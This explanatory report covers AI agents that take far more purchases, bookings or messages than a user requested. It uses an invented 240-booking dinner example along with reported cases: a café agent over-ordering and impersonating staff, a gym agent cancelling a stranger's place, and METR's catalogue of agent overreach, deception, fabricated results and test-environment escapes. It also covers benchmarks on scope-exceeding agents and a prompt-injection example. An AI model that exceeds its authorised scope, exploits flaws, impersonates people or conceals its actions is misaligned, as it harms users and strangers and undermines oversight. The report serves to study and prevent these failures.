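# Runaway bulk purchases and bookings by AI assistants

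## What a runaway bulk action is

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task for a user by using software tools in repeated steps. Some agents shop, pay invoices or book tables. A runaway bulk action occurs when a user makes an ordinary request that calls for one transaction or a few, and such an agent carries out dozens or hundreds. The user never asked for the extra transactions, and no attacker has interfered. The agent has gone beyond the *scope* of the request, which is what the user authorised, including how many actions and how much money.

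Tools of this sort reached ordinary users in 2026. In June, Visa announced that it had embedded its payment network in ChatGPT, letting the chatbot complete purchases at potentially any merchant that accepts Visa, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visa lets ChatGPT spend your money, promising new guardrails for AI shopping* (2026). By August, ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, had agreed with Yelp, Resy and OpenTable to bring restaurant reservations into the chat, as Android Authority reported in *ChatGPT can now help secure your spot at a restaurant* (2026). OpenClaw, a free program that people run on their own computers, does more on its own. It breaks a goal into steps, finds and installs the tools it needs, and prompts the user only for passwords or payment details, according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*.

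All of these can take *consequential actions*, meaning actions that cost money, bind the user, affect other people or are hard to undo. An agent that books too many restaurants leaves tables empty and may leave the user with a bill, while a chatbot that recommends too many only wastes a minute of the user's time.

### The agent loop

A language model produces text and cannot itself reserve a table. *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, states that the model emits a structured request, known as a *tool call*, and other software runs the operation. For a booking, the tool call might contain the name of the booking tool, the restaurant, the date, the time and the party size.

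A second guide, Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, describes the cycle in which these calls happen. Other agents follow broadly the same pattern.

1. The software around the model sends it the user's request, a description of the available tools and the conversation so far.
2. The model replies with text, with one or more tool calls, or with both.
3. The software runs each call and adds the result (a confirmed booking, say, or an error) to the conversation.
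4. The model receives the longer conversation and makes its next choice.
5. The cycle ends when the model produces a reply that contains no tool call. The software passes that reply to the user as the final answer.

Anthropic illustrates the cycle with a request to fix the failing tests in a code file. The model requests a test run, and three tests fail. It reads the relevant files, edits one of them and requests another run, in which all the tests pass. Its fourth reply is a plain sentence reporting the fix, which ends the loop.

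Step 5 matters most for bulk actions, because nothing in the basic loop compares the number of completed actions with the number the user had in mind. After each result, the model judges whether the work is done, and the loop stops only when it decides that it is. Developers can also cap the number of cycles, but Anthropic leaves that cap off by default and notes in its guide that an open-ended prompt can run for a long time without limits.

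### An invented example

Consider a case that never happened. A user writes to an agent: "make sure we have somewhere good for dinner for six on Saturday". The agent searches, finds a restaurant with a free table and books it. A human assistant would report back at this point. In the invented case, the model's next reply contains another booking call, for a place with better reviews, and the reply after that contains one more. The agent makes one booking every 30 seconds for two hours, 240 in all. The party of six uses one of them. Of the 239 others, 60 carry a no-show fee of $20 a head, which comes to

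60 × 6 × $20 = $7,200.

Meanwhile the restaurants are holding 239 tables, or 1,434 seats, for nobody.

The fee is realistic. A pizzeria in Philadelphia charges $15 a person for a missed booking, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenTable begins adding a 2% service fee to some transactions* (2026), and CBS News reports in *Making a restaurant reservation?* that fees at most restaurants are $25 a person or less. The pace is also plausible, since *Resy*, Anthropic's page for a connector between Claude and that booking service, advertises a table secured in seconds. The share of bookings with a fee, one in four, is made up.

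The example also assumes a booking tool without the obstacles that would make this failure harder in the real world. Under its *Terms of Use*, OpenTable forbids a user to hold more than one personal reservation for the same meal, and suspends an account after four no-shows in twelve months. Its software enforces something like the first rule by preventing a diner from making another reservation within two hours before or after an existing one, according to OpenTable's *Helping restaurants manage no-shows*. Many websites block automated visitors altogether, sometimes by design and sometimes because an ordinary "prove you are human" test stops them, as Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* describes.

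The $7,200 figure also depends on nobody cancelling. OpenTable sends a confirmation for every reservation, so a user who found 240 of them in the inbox on Friday could still cancel most of the bookings, subject to each restaurant's deadline. The figure is better read as a bad outcome within the example than as a forecast. No confirmed case has surfaced of one assistant making hundreds of separate purchases or bookings from a vague goal, but parts of the example have appeared in reported incidents.

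The bill also leaves out most of the people who lose money. On 179 of the unused bookings, the user pays nothing and the restaurant bears the whole loss. One owner told the Star Tribune, a Minnesota newspaper, that she had 100 reservations for a Valentine's Day and served about 65 diners. CBS News notes that even where a fee applies, about $25 a person does not cover the restaurant's loss.

### Three conditions

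The example works only because the goal has no stated quantity, the action is easy to repeat, and nothing checks the model's choice before it takes effect.

The user's request gives the number of diners but not the number of tables to book. "Make sure" could even be read as an invitation to book a backup. By comparison, when Visa's product chief, Jack Forestell, presented the ChatGPT link, his example was a customer who wants a pair of wireless headphones under $150, the Los Angeles Times reported. That request fixes the number at one and limits the price, so the agent is done once it has bought a pair. The code-fixing request also has a clear end point, when the tests pass. "Somewhere good" has no clear end point, because a better restaurant could always turn up in the next search.

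OpenTable does not charge diners directly for ordinary reservations, the Inquirer notes, so the 240th booking costs no more upfront than the first. The harm comes later, on Saturday night, and much of it falls on strangers. Deposits would limit the number of bookings. CBS News reports that Torrisi, a Manhattan restaurant, charges $50 a person at booking, or $300 for a party of six. If every restaurant did the same, a $5,000 card limit would block the seventeenth such booking.

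Today's mainstream products are least likely to meet the **no-check** condition. Resy's announcement of bookings in ChatGPT described a diner who selects a time, enters personal details and confirms the reservation. Google's search assistant finds available tables and links to the booking page, where the user takes the last step, according to Google's *AI Mode in Search gets new agentic features and expands globally*. OpenAI's wallet for agents, launched in the United States in November 2026, shows the user the products, the amount and the card before each purchase and waits for approval, for instance by fingerprint, as the Polish site MediaNews reported in *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*. In any of these designs, the invented user would have had to approve a second table, and would presumably have refused.

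However, the user or the developer can often remove this check. Anthropic's kit for building agents lets a developer put a tool on an approved list, after which every call to it runs without a prompt. This is a *standing permission*, one approval that covers all later actions of the same kind. MediaNews reports that Walmart has announced agent profiles under which the customer approves each purchase by default but can instead let the agent spend up to a set limit, such as $50, $100 or $200. According to the same report, OpenAI plans to let users set limits within which an agent can buy more independently. These limits cap spending but do little to restrict free bookings, which don't count toward them.

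### Neighbouring failures

An agent can do damage for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post about a feature of its coding agent, distinguishes four. The agent may understand the goal and try to help, but take more initiative than the user would approve, which Anthropic calls "overeager". It may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect. Someone may have planted instructions that hijack it. Or it may pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tests for this last case but had not seen it in practice when it published the post.

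The dinner example is a case of overeagerness, or *over-eager completion*, which means going beyond the scope of a harmless request to finish it. A runaway bulk action is over-eager completion that results in many purchases or bookings. *AI Concierge Services*, a post on liability by the law firm Morgan Lewis, gives a hypothetical example that is closer to an honest mistake, in which an assistant reserves a single hotel in Naples, Florida, for a traveller flying to Rome.

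In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email that the agent reads while working, and the model follows them as though the user had written them. For example, a restaurant page could hide an instruction to reserve every evening of the month. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, worries more about these attacks than about agents that do damage by accident. He also cites a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running in auto mode. Willison would love to believe that the problem is solved. Even if it were, the dinner example would still be a problem, because no page in it contains hostile text. A filter for suspicious text cannot help when the only instruction is the user's own, but blocking the action itself can help in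 both cases.

A runaway bulk action also differs from fraud, and the difference determines who pays. In ordinary card fraud a stranger uses the card, whereas the user in the example willingly gave the assistant access. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that under US rules for electronic transfers from consumer accounts, a payment is presumed authorised if the consumer gave an agent the credentials to make payments, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. For credit cards, the test is whether the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority. This arguably covers an agent that overstepped, though the cardholder keeps some ability to dispute goods or services that did not arrive as agreed. OpenTable's terms more clearly treat an AI agent's actions as the user's own and make the user responsible for checking them.

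In a dispute, Visa asks whether the consumer meant to buy and whether the merchant processed the sale correctly. Forestell acknowledged to the Los Angeles Times that a case may pass both tests even though "something happened in the middle that caused a problem". Visa is changing the data it collects with such payments for that reason. According to CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, American Express has gone further and promised eligible customers protection from charges caused by an agent's error, but only for purchases through specified agents.

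A bulk purchase or booking can be large without being runaway. In a British trial, an agent paid for nine small pizzas from a customer's bank account, but the group had confirmed the order first, according to TechRadar's *This is possibly the last Black Friday as we know it*. Reservation scalpers program bots to take every table the moment a restaurant releases them, so that they can resell them, a New York restaurant manager told FOX Business in *Restaurateur says 'fighting for our lives' against reservation scalping trend*. She said that no-shows, normally 5% to 10% of a night's bookings, jumped to 25% in 2023. A scalper's bot and a runaway agent would look much the same to the restaurant, but the scalper's bot does what its owner wants, so asking the owner to confirm would not stop it.

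### Excess in kind and excess in quantity

Research on overeager agents has concentrated on agents that do something nobody requested. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as overeager if the prompt does not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something in the computer's environment or reads something sensitive. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files, and the agent deletes the junk along with an old file that holds the only copy of a set of production passwords. *SNARE* (2026), a later benchmark, adopts the same notion. In 19.51% of its harmless tasks, the agent completed the task and also performed unauthorised actions, but the scenarios were built to bring this behaviour out, so the figure does not show how often it happens in daily use.

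This is excess in kind, and booking agents do it too. One removed another customer from a gym's waiting list, as The Indian Express reported in *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*.

The dinner example shows excess in quantity, which the definition handles awkwardly. If A contains the action "book a table for six on Saturday", then each of the 240 bookings, taken singly, lies inside A, and the agent never oversteps. To catch the failure, A has to change as the agent works, so that it includes booking a table only until the party has one. If the user wanted n actions and the agent took N, the excess is N − n, here 240 − 1 = 239, and inspecting any single booking won't reveal it. A rule against forbidden kinds of action might have stopped the gym agent, but it would have allowed all 240 bookings.

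The value of n is not always clear. A good human assistant might hold two tables while the party decides, and few users would object. Nobody would defend holding 240, but reasonable people would disagree about some numbers in between, and the user's request does not specify which are acceptable.

Some cases mix the two forms. Anthropic describes a user who asked its coding agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated lines of work in a code project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user had asked for branches to be deleted, but may have meant only the copies on their own machine. An agent can also overspend without repeating an action. CBS News reports that an agent told to find its user a speaking slot at Davos secured one for $30,000, which he could not afford.

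## Reported cases of agents that ordered, booked or sent too much

The longest run of separate purchases in the reported cases is ten, compared with the 240 tables that the invented dinner agent booked. Mona, an AI agent that manages a café in Stockholm, placed the ten orders with one supplier of disposable goods in 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery fees, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Another agent sent more than 500 text messages.

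### Ten orders in 48 hours

Mona belongs to Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that gives AI agents real businesses to run and watches what happens. The café opened in mid-April 2026. Human baristas make the coffee, and Mona handles most of the rest, including hiring and stock. Hanna Petersson, a member of the company's technical staff, told the Associated Press that the team had instructed Mona to try to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the operational details by itself and ask for new tools if it needed them.

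Those instructions don't specify any products or amounts. They also served as standing permission to order stock, because Mona didn't need a person to approve each purchase.

AP lists orders for 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a tiny café, along with canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' post about the experiment, which also lists nine litres of coconut milk and 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas eventually put the oddest purchases on a shelf in view of customers and called it the Hall of Shame.

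The 6,000 napkins and the ten orders are different faults. Any café uses napkins, and a very large pack may be the cheapest way to buy them, so 6,000 is too many only relative to the number of customers. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café logged fewer than ten purchases on most days. At that rate, with one napkin per purchase, 6,000 napkins last more than 600 days. The ten orders look wasteful however many customers came in, because a single delivery could presumably have carried most of the goods. A limit on the number of orders would have stopped most of the ten, but it wouldn't have prevented the napkin purchase if Mona bought them all at once.

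Petersson told AP that Mona's limited *context window*, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, likely caused the ordering problems. When older orders fall outside it, she said, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past". If the café still needs napkins, the model may then order them again because the earlier order is no longer in its context.

Forgetting past purchases is a plausible explanation for repeat orders, and it fits another of Mona's lapses. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that the agent booked a 150-person event and never told the staff. But forgetting would not lead an agent to buy eggs that nobody can cook. It may not explain the ten orders either. Petersson was talking about ordering trouble in general, and an agent with a perfect memory could still place ten orders in two days if it bought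 each item as soon as it noticed the need.

If Petersson is right that Mona lost track of its orders and misjudged what was in the stockroom, its case is less like the dinner example than it appears from the numbers. Showing Mona a list of its recent orders might have solved the problem. The dinner agent can already see all its bookings, but it keeps making more because the next restaurant might be better.

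PYMNTS reports that Mona also, without authorisation, impersonated Andon Labs employees in emails to the alcohol licensing department, reasoning that officials would answer a human name faster. After the company told it to stop, it impersonated a different employee.

The $106 in delivery fees was a small part of the café's losses, about half a percent or less of its starting budget. Nextgov/FCW reported that by June the budget had shrunk from 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) to 18,486 kronor, a drop of 93.8%. AP puts the original budget at a little over $21,000 and notes that much of the spending went on one-time setup costs. Mona also lost money by ordering too late. According to PYMNTS, it missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and placed expensive emergency orders through a grocery delivery service instead. One arrived at 5 a.m., so a barista came in on his day off.

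According to the post that Willison quotes, Mona often sent the supplier several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change an order after making a mistake. It is unclear how often this worked, but the goods on the Hall of Shame shelf evidently stayed. The emails also made the mistake a problem for people who had never signed up for the experiment. Willison considers this unethical and argues that a human should stay in the loop for outgoing actions that affect other people.

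By June, Mona had started ordering too little. Andon Labs had moved the agent from Google's Gemini to OpenAI's GPT 5.5, and it now double-checked the stock down to the box. Yet when the Nextgov/FCW reporter visited, most of the menu was unavailable and Mona had ordered no cinnamon buns. The new model may buy more cautiously, but the café was also nearly out of money, so the change is hard to attribute to the model alone.

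This is the best documented of the cases. Andon Labs published its own agent's mistakes, a named employee discussed them with AP, and reporters could visit the café. The figure of ten orders is a little less certain than the account of the napkins, because it comes from PYMNTS, which drew on a post Andon Labs published on 4 May. PYMNTS also reports that the company describes the café as a controlled environment for bringing out failures. The case therefore shows that an agent with a budget can over-order, but not how often agents do.

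### More than 500 messages

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, began experimenting with OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. He used it to compile a news digest and send it to his inbox at 5:30 every morning. Then he gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. By his account in Bloomberg's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*, the agent sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also texted random contacts.

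This case is the closest match in number to the dinner example, with more than twice as many messages as the example's 240 bookings. It is much weaker as evidence of over-eager completion, because the cause is unknown. The Bloomberg story describes the morning digest but not the request, if there was one, that set off the messages. The model may have judged after each message that another would help. A fault in the surrounding software could also have sent the same text repeatedly, with little input from the model. Security researchers quoted in the story warn that OpenClaw is vulnerable to prompt injection, but none of them links Boyd's messages to an attack.

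Boyd said the program "wasn't buggy. It was dangerous." He also called it half-baked and haphazardly assembled, which sounds more like a complaint about the software than about the model's judgement, and he patched OpenClaw's code himself. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, told Bloomberg that the project was unfinished and that he had built it for technically skilled people who understand the risks. He disputed that he had released it too early but, in the remarks Bloomberg quotes, did not dispute that the program had sent the messages.

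Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (4 February 2026) mentions no financial loss. The harm was presumably annoyance and some embarrassment, but a message can't be taken back once a stranger has read it. The evidence is one man's account, which he gave under his own name to an established news organisation soon after the event.

How far this applies to purchases depends on what could stop the agent's next action. An agent can send a text message without payment, stock or the recipient's acceptance, but a purchase needs at least a working card. Restaurant bookings without a deposit are somewhere in between, arguably closer to text messages.

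### The gym waiting list

The gym agent did something worse than Boyd's, but only once. Its user, whom press reports identify only as Andrew, works for an Australian company that sells AI products to businesses. He found booking gym classes a chore and handed the job to OpenClaw, which was running on Claude Opus 4.6, according to Willison (2026).

The agent first found that the booking software did not enforce the gym's limit on how far ahead a member could book. Accounts differ on what it did next. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that it booked Andrew into classes months beyond the limit. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* reports that it only offered him the option. In the second account, the agent arguably behaved well, because it asked before using the loophole.

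According to the original report by the Australian broadcaster ABC News, quoted in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026), Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked the agent if it was possible to move him to the top. The agent found that the software let one customer cancel another's place. Without asking first, it tried this on the person at the head of the list, described the attempt as a test, and told Andrew that he had moved "from #4 to #3 already".

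Andrew asked the agent to undo the cancellation. It apologised and said it could not restore the stranger's place in the queue, so that person would have to rejoin the list. Andrew then had it write to the software's supplier about the flaw. Nobody has reported a financial cost. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* found no sign that anyone had told the stranger why they lost their place.

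IBTimes UK reports that Andrew took first place, which cannot be right if the agent's message was accurate, because removing one of the three people ahead of him would have left him third. To move him to first place, as he had asked about, the agent would have had to remove the other two as well. It stopped after one removal and reported back, so the excess was in the kind of action it took, not the quantity. Removing all three would have been a small excess in quantity too.

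Commentators disagree about where the fault lies. Schneier, a security expert, takes the case as proof that AI systems will find and exploit any vulnerability, and concludes that defences must improve very fast. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government agency responsible for cyber security, treats it as a problem with the agent. Its notice, ASD (2026), cites the case as an example of goal misalignment, meaning that the agent achieved the task in a way the user had not intended or explicitly approved. Both can be right, because the cancellation would have been prevented either by a simple check in the gym's software or by an agent that asked before touching someone else's booking. The software check is needed to stop people who exploit the flaw on purpose, and an agent that asks first is needed for other websites that have their own flaws.

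IBTimes UK identifies three offences in Australia's Commonwealth Criminal Code that cover conduct of this kind, but each requires proof that the person knew the access or the change was unauthorised. Andrew had only asked about a place in a class. No charges have been reported.

All these accounts, including the government notice, are based on the ABC report, so they add little to its evidence. Andrew himself called the episode "a warning signal to use it responsibly", according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*. Neither Anthropic nor the developer of the gym's software answered requests for comment. The main evidence that a stranger lost a place therefore seems to be the agent's own message. That is decent evidence, but models sometimes misreport what they have done, and a record from the gym would settle the matter.

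### Davos and the 72 eggs

The remaining two cases are reported in less detail. According to CBS News, the Davos speaking slot cost $30,000, over four times the bill in the dinner example, and the agent incurred it with a single commitment. A cap on the number of actions would not have prevented this, but a modest spending cap would have, if the agent had to pay through the capped account and could not agree to an invoice instead.

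The story of the 72 eggs, from November 2026, rests on one user's screenshots. Screenshots are easy to fake or crop, so the case can't count as confirmed without a receipt or a second witness. Even if the story is true, the cause could have been a mistake over pack size in a single order rather than repeated purchases, since six boxes of a dozen make 72 eggs.

### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

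Individual stories like these become public when a user happens to talk to a journalist. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, has collected incidents more systematically. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR gathered them for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which assesses the agents that large AI companies use internally, and adds new cases as it finds them.

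The incidents come from three places:

- METR took 24 from public documents, and believes that most of these happened during real use. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes on the testing of new models, supplied 21 of them, and an OpenAI blog post supplied the other three.
- A further 18 occurred in METR's own tests of what models can do.
- Companies that took part in the assessment shared two anonymously.

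METR did not aim for a representative sample. It judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating and kept those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. It left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic's disclosures about three of its models make up 21 of the catalogue's 44 entries, probably more because Anthropic publishes a lot than because its agents misbehave more than others. METR also warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

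Each incident has one score for *overreach* (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and another for *deception* (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task. Higher up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. A Claude model then places each incident within its tier, and for overreach it considers how hard the same thing would have been for a human.

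In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took active steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists four kinds of behaviour in the catalogue: escapes from closed test environments, agents giving themselves extra access rights, fabricated results and attempts to cover tracks. The list doesn't mention payments or bookings, though the 44 entries could still include some.

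A runaway booking agent would also be a poor fit for METR's scale. A patient person with a list of restaurants could make the 240 bookings, and the agent hides nothing, so the case would score near the bottom for skill and concealment. It might not qualify at all, because an agent that sincerely believed the user wanted the best possible table would not be *knowingly* exceeding its scope. METR designed the scale to find agents that might escape human control, so a low overreach score would be a poor guide to the size of the bill.

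### How well the record attests bulk purchases

The evidence for runaway bulk purchases in the strict sense is weak, because none of these cases involves hundreds of separate purchases or bookings. The largest number of purchases was Mona's ten, which may have resulted more from forgetfulness than from overeagerness. The largest number of actions of any kind was Boyd's 500 messages, and nobody has established their cause.

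The separate parts of this failure are better documented than the failure as a whole. Mona's case shows that an agent with an open-ended goal and a standing permission can buy things in amounts that make no sense to the people around it. The gym agent's case shows that a loosely worded request can lead to an action that the agent cannot reverse and that affects a stranger. If Boyd's account is accurate, a consumer agent can repeat an outgoing action hundreds of times before anyone stops it.

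Speed is probably not the obstacle either. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or about 290 an hour, according to The Decoder. The dinner agent needs only 120 an hour. The comparison is loose, because more than one model took part and the actions were steps in a break-in, not purchases. The total also doesn't by itself show excess, since an agent may need thousands of small steps to do one thing.

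Boyd is a software engineer, Andrew works in the AI industry, and Andon Labs tests agents as its business. All three gave an agent unusual freedom, and two of them used a program that its creator describes as unfinished. Their experience may not apply to a shopping assistant that asks for a fingerprint before each payment, but it is more relevant when users switch such checks off.

The table sorts the five cases by the two forms of excess.

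| Case | Excess in kind | Excess in quantity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mona, Stockholm café (2026) | Emails in employees' names | Ten orders to one supplier in 48 hours; 6,000 napkins; 3,000 gloves | Andon Labs' own account; a named employee; reporters' visits |
| OpenClaw messages (early 2026) | Texts to random contacts | More than 500 messages to the user and his wife | The user, by name; cause unknown |
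| Gym classes (August 2026) | Use of a flaw to get round the booking limit; removal of a stranger from a waiting list | None reported | The user, by first name, and the agent's messages, all through one ABC report |
| Davos speaking slot | A $30,000 commitment when asked to find a slot | None: one commitment | CBS News |
| 72 eggs (November 2026) | None | 72 eggs, if the story is true | One user's screenshots |

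## How an assistant turns a vague request into permission to act

Andrew asked whether his agent could move him up a gym waiting list, and the agent cancelled a stranger's place. Andon Labs told Mona, an AI agent, to run a café profitably, and Mona bought 6,000 napkins. Both requests left details unspecified, and the model filled them in before acting. Users mostly want this, because an assistant may save them little effort if they have to specify the restaurant, the hour and the cancellation terms.

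### Five gaps in one request

In an invented example, a user wrote "make sure we have somewhere good for dinner for six on Saturday". The request specifies the day and the party size but leaves at least five other details open.

- Is it a question or an order? "Make sure" is an order, though perhaps only an order to check that a booking exists. If the user had written "is there anywhere good for six on Saturday?", a list of restaurants would have answered it, and even one booking would have been too many.
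- Which action does the user want? An agent could book a table, join a waiting list, or suggest a few places and let the user pick. The invented agent went straight to booking.
- Which target? The request names no restaurant, neighbourhood or time, and the agent treated each place it found as a new candidate.
- How many? The agent made 240 bookings where one would have done.
- At what price? The user set no limit on fees, so the agent had no budget to compare the $7,200 with.

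To make a booking, the model has to fill some of these gaps but not others. Each call must name a restaurant, so the model has to choose one. No field records how many tables the user wants in total, so the number booked is just the number of calls. Software that rejects incomplete calls would catch a missing date, but it would not stop the 240 calls in the example, because each one is complete.

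The call also doesn't record who supplied each value. The user supplied the party size and the model supplied the restaurant's name, but the booking service receives both in the same form, so it can't distinguish the model's guess from the user's instruction.

### When an action has permission

In linguistics, a *presupposition* is a claim that a sentence takes for granted. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" presupposes that only one reservation is in that name. Listeners normally accept such claims unless somebody objects. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents, which may have to learn from a search result that such a claim is false.

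They turn it into a rule for when an agent may act. Let σ be the set of situations that fit everything the agent has observed, and φ the set of situations in which a given claim is true. The claim is settled if σ ⊆ φ, refuted if the two sets have nothing in common, and open otherwise. The agent may act only if each claim behind the action meets at least one of these conditions:

1. The claim is settled.
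2. The agent asked about the claim, and the user confirmed it or authorised the action anyway.
3. The agent told the user about the doubt while the user could still undo the action.

The dinner request arguably assumes that the party has no table yet. Strictly, the agent should check the user's existing reservations before making even the first booking. Once that booking goes through, the assumption is false and the agent has the confirmation to prove it, so the second booking lacks permission unless the user hears about it in time. This reasoning identifies excess in quantity, which the definition from Qu and colleagues handles poorly.

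The rule has two weaknesses for this purpose. Someone has to decide which claims a request takes for granted, and "the party has no table *good enough* yet" would let the agent continue. The third condition is also lenient, because an agent could make 240 free bookings and still comply if it reported them all before the cancellation deadlines. Until then, 239 restaurants would have held a table that the party didn't need.

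Agents often act without telling the user that more than one record might match the request. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 agents a way to undo their action, the more cautious ones acted more often. Of the 12 agents that went ahead despite a sign of a second matching record, 11 told the user about it in at most half of those runs.

### What changes when the user states the limit

The simplest remedy for a gap in a request is for the user to fill it. Qu and colleagues measured how much this helps with coding agents. They wrote 76 pairs of prompts, identical except that one prompt in each pair included a "Scope of consent" block stating what the agent was allowed to do. Their software counted a run as overeager if the agent took any of the out-of-bounds actions they had defined as traps.

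They ran the pairs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with three models. With the Chinese model GLM-4.6, the agent overstepped in none of the 76 tasks when the block was present and in 13 (17.1%) when it was missing. Without the block, the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7.

According to the paper, an agent given the block checks its actions against the text instead of working out the limits itself. Without the block, it has to infer from context that an old password file isn't rubbish, and it sometimes gets this wrong. This matters for testing, because a prompt that lists the limits can make an agent look better at judging them than it is. The explanation is more encouraging for users, because if agents follow limits they can read, it is worth including one in the request, such as "book one table".

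However, 17.1 points probably overstates the general effect. The researchers chose the 76 tasks by hand to isolate this one factor, and they describe the result as an upper bound from a sensitive group. Their main benchmark has 500 scenarios and varies five things at once, including the wording, the number of files and how clearly the prompt marked the boundary. On that benchmark, the same model in the same product overstepped in 14.4% of tasks with no stated boundary and about 12% with an explicit one. That 2.6-point gap is small enough to be chance. Results in the smaller test were also unstable, as MiniMax's rate without the block was 21.1% with one random seed and 6.6% with another.

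Stating a limit probably helps, though how much is uncertain, and the agent may still exceed it. For example, a user who writes "one table" has made the request unambiguous, but the agent could still book several.

### Broad trust and insistent users

Mona's instructions left the operational details to the agent. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar grant of trust across a wide range of simulated office tasks. In half of the runs, the agent's instructions described it as trusted to operate independently within its normal scope. In the other half, they strictly prohibited actions outside normal operations and required the agent to watch for risks in its own behaviour. The warning lowered the rate of unsafe behaviour for most types of risk.

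The benchmark tested 12 models on 1,072 scenarios, each with two versions of the instructions, for a total of 25,728 runs. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs. This figure doesn't apply to the dinner example, because the "user" in these runs was another AI model assigned to apply pressure. In one scenario, an agent asked to review a building permit and prepare a status update finds that a fire-safety inspection is still pending. The simulated user tells it not to turn the task into a full re-review, and in the next message orders it to apply the update and correct any mismatch later. The agent then moves the permit to final closeout.

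Real users do say "just sort it out", and an agent may well treat that impatience as permission to act. But the invented diner sent a single friendly sentence, so pressure doesn't explain the dinner agent's behaviour. The effect of the warning does carry over to real use, and it suggests that the developer's standing instructions influence how much permission an agent reads into a request.

### The product around the model

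A user who types the same request into two products may get very different behaviour, even if the same model runs both. Qu and colleagues ran about 7,500 tests with four coding products and six models, three of which they tried in every product. The table shows the share of runs in which each combination of product and model overstepped.

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
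|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands (open source) | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

OpenHands is built to ask before it continues, while the other three proceed by default. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, so how often a model oversteps depends on the software around it. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the others, which suggests that asking did not get in the way of the work. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because OpenHands had ten minutes per task while the others had five, and its timed-out runs were excluded.

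The rates have other limitations. A higher rate doesn't always mean worse damage. In Claude Code, Sonnet overstepped more than twice as often as GLM-4.6 but set off 14 traps of the most serious kind, while GLM set off 39. The scoring software was also strict. When people reviewed a sample of 50, they agreed with 19 of the 25 cases it flagged, and all six disagreements came from one category of task with a faulty rule. The researchers had also disabled the products' permission gates, so the results are weak evidence about users who approve each command.

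### From deleting files to booking tables

A booking agent and a coding agent can run on the same model, and both have to work out the limits of a request from its context. The general findings probably transfer. An agent will overstep less if the user states the limit, and even less if the product makes it stop and ask.

The percentages are much less likely to transfer to purchases and bookings. The benchmark's traps are forbidden *kinds* of action, and it can include only limits that someone could list before the run. A limit like "stop at a sensible number" is hard to list. The booking limit may also be easier to infer. A coding agent may need to open a file to learn that it matters, whereas anyone knows that six people need only one dinner reservation on a Saturday, and models have been trained on a lot of text about dinner.

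The benchmark includes a category on overstepping in communication, which is perhaps the closest it comes to contacting a restaurant. In a repeat of the main test, the four products overstepped in 0% to 4% of these runs. That is somewhat reassuring, but there were only 25 such scenarios, and the monitoring software was built for commands on a computer and could miss a change made on a remote service, such as a booking.

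### Stopping at a hole in the request

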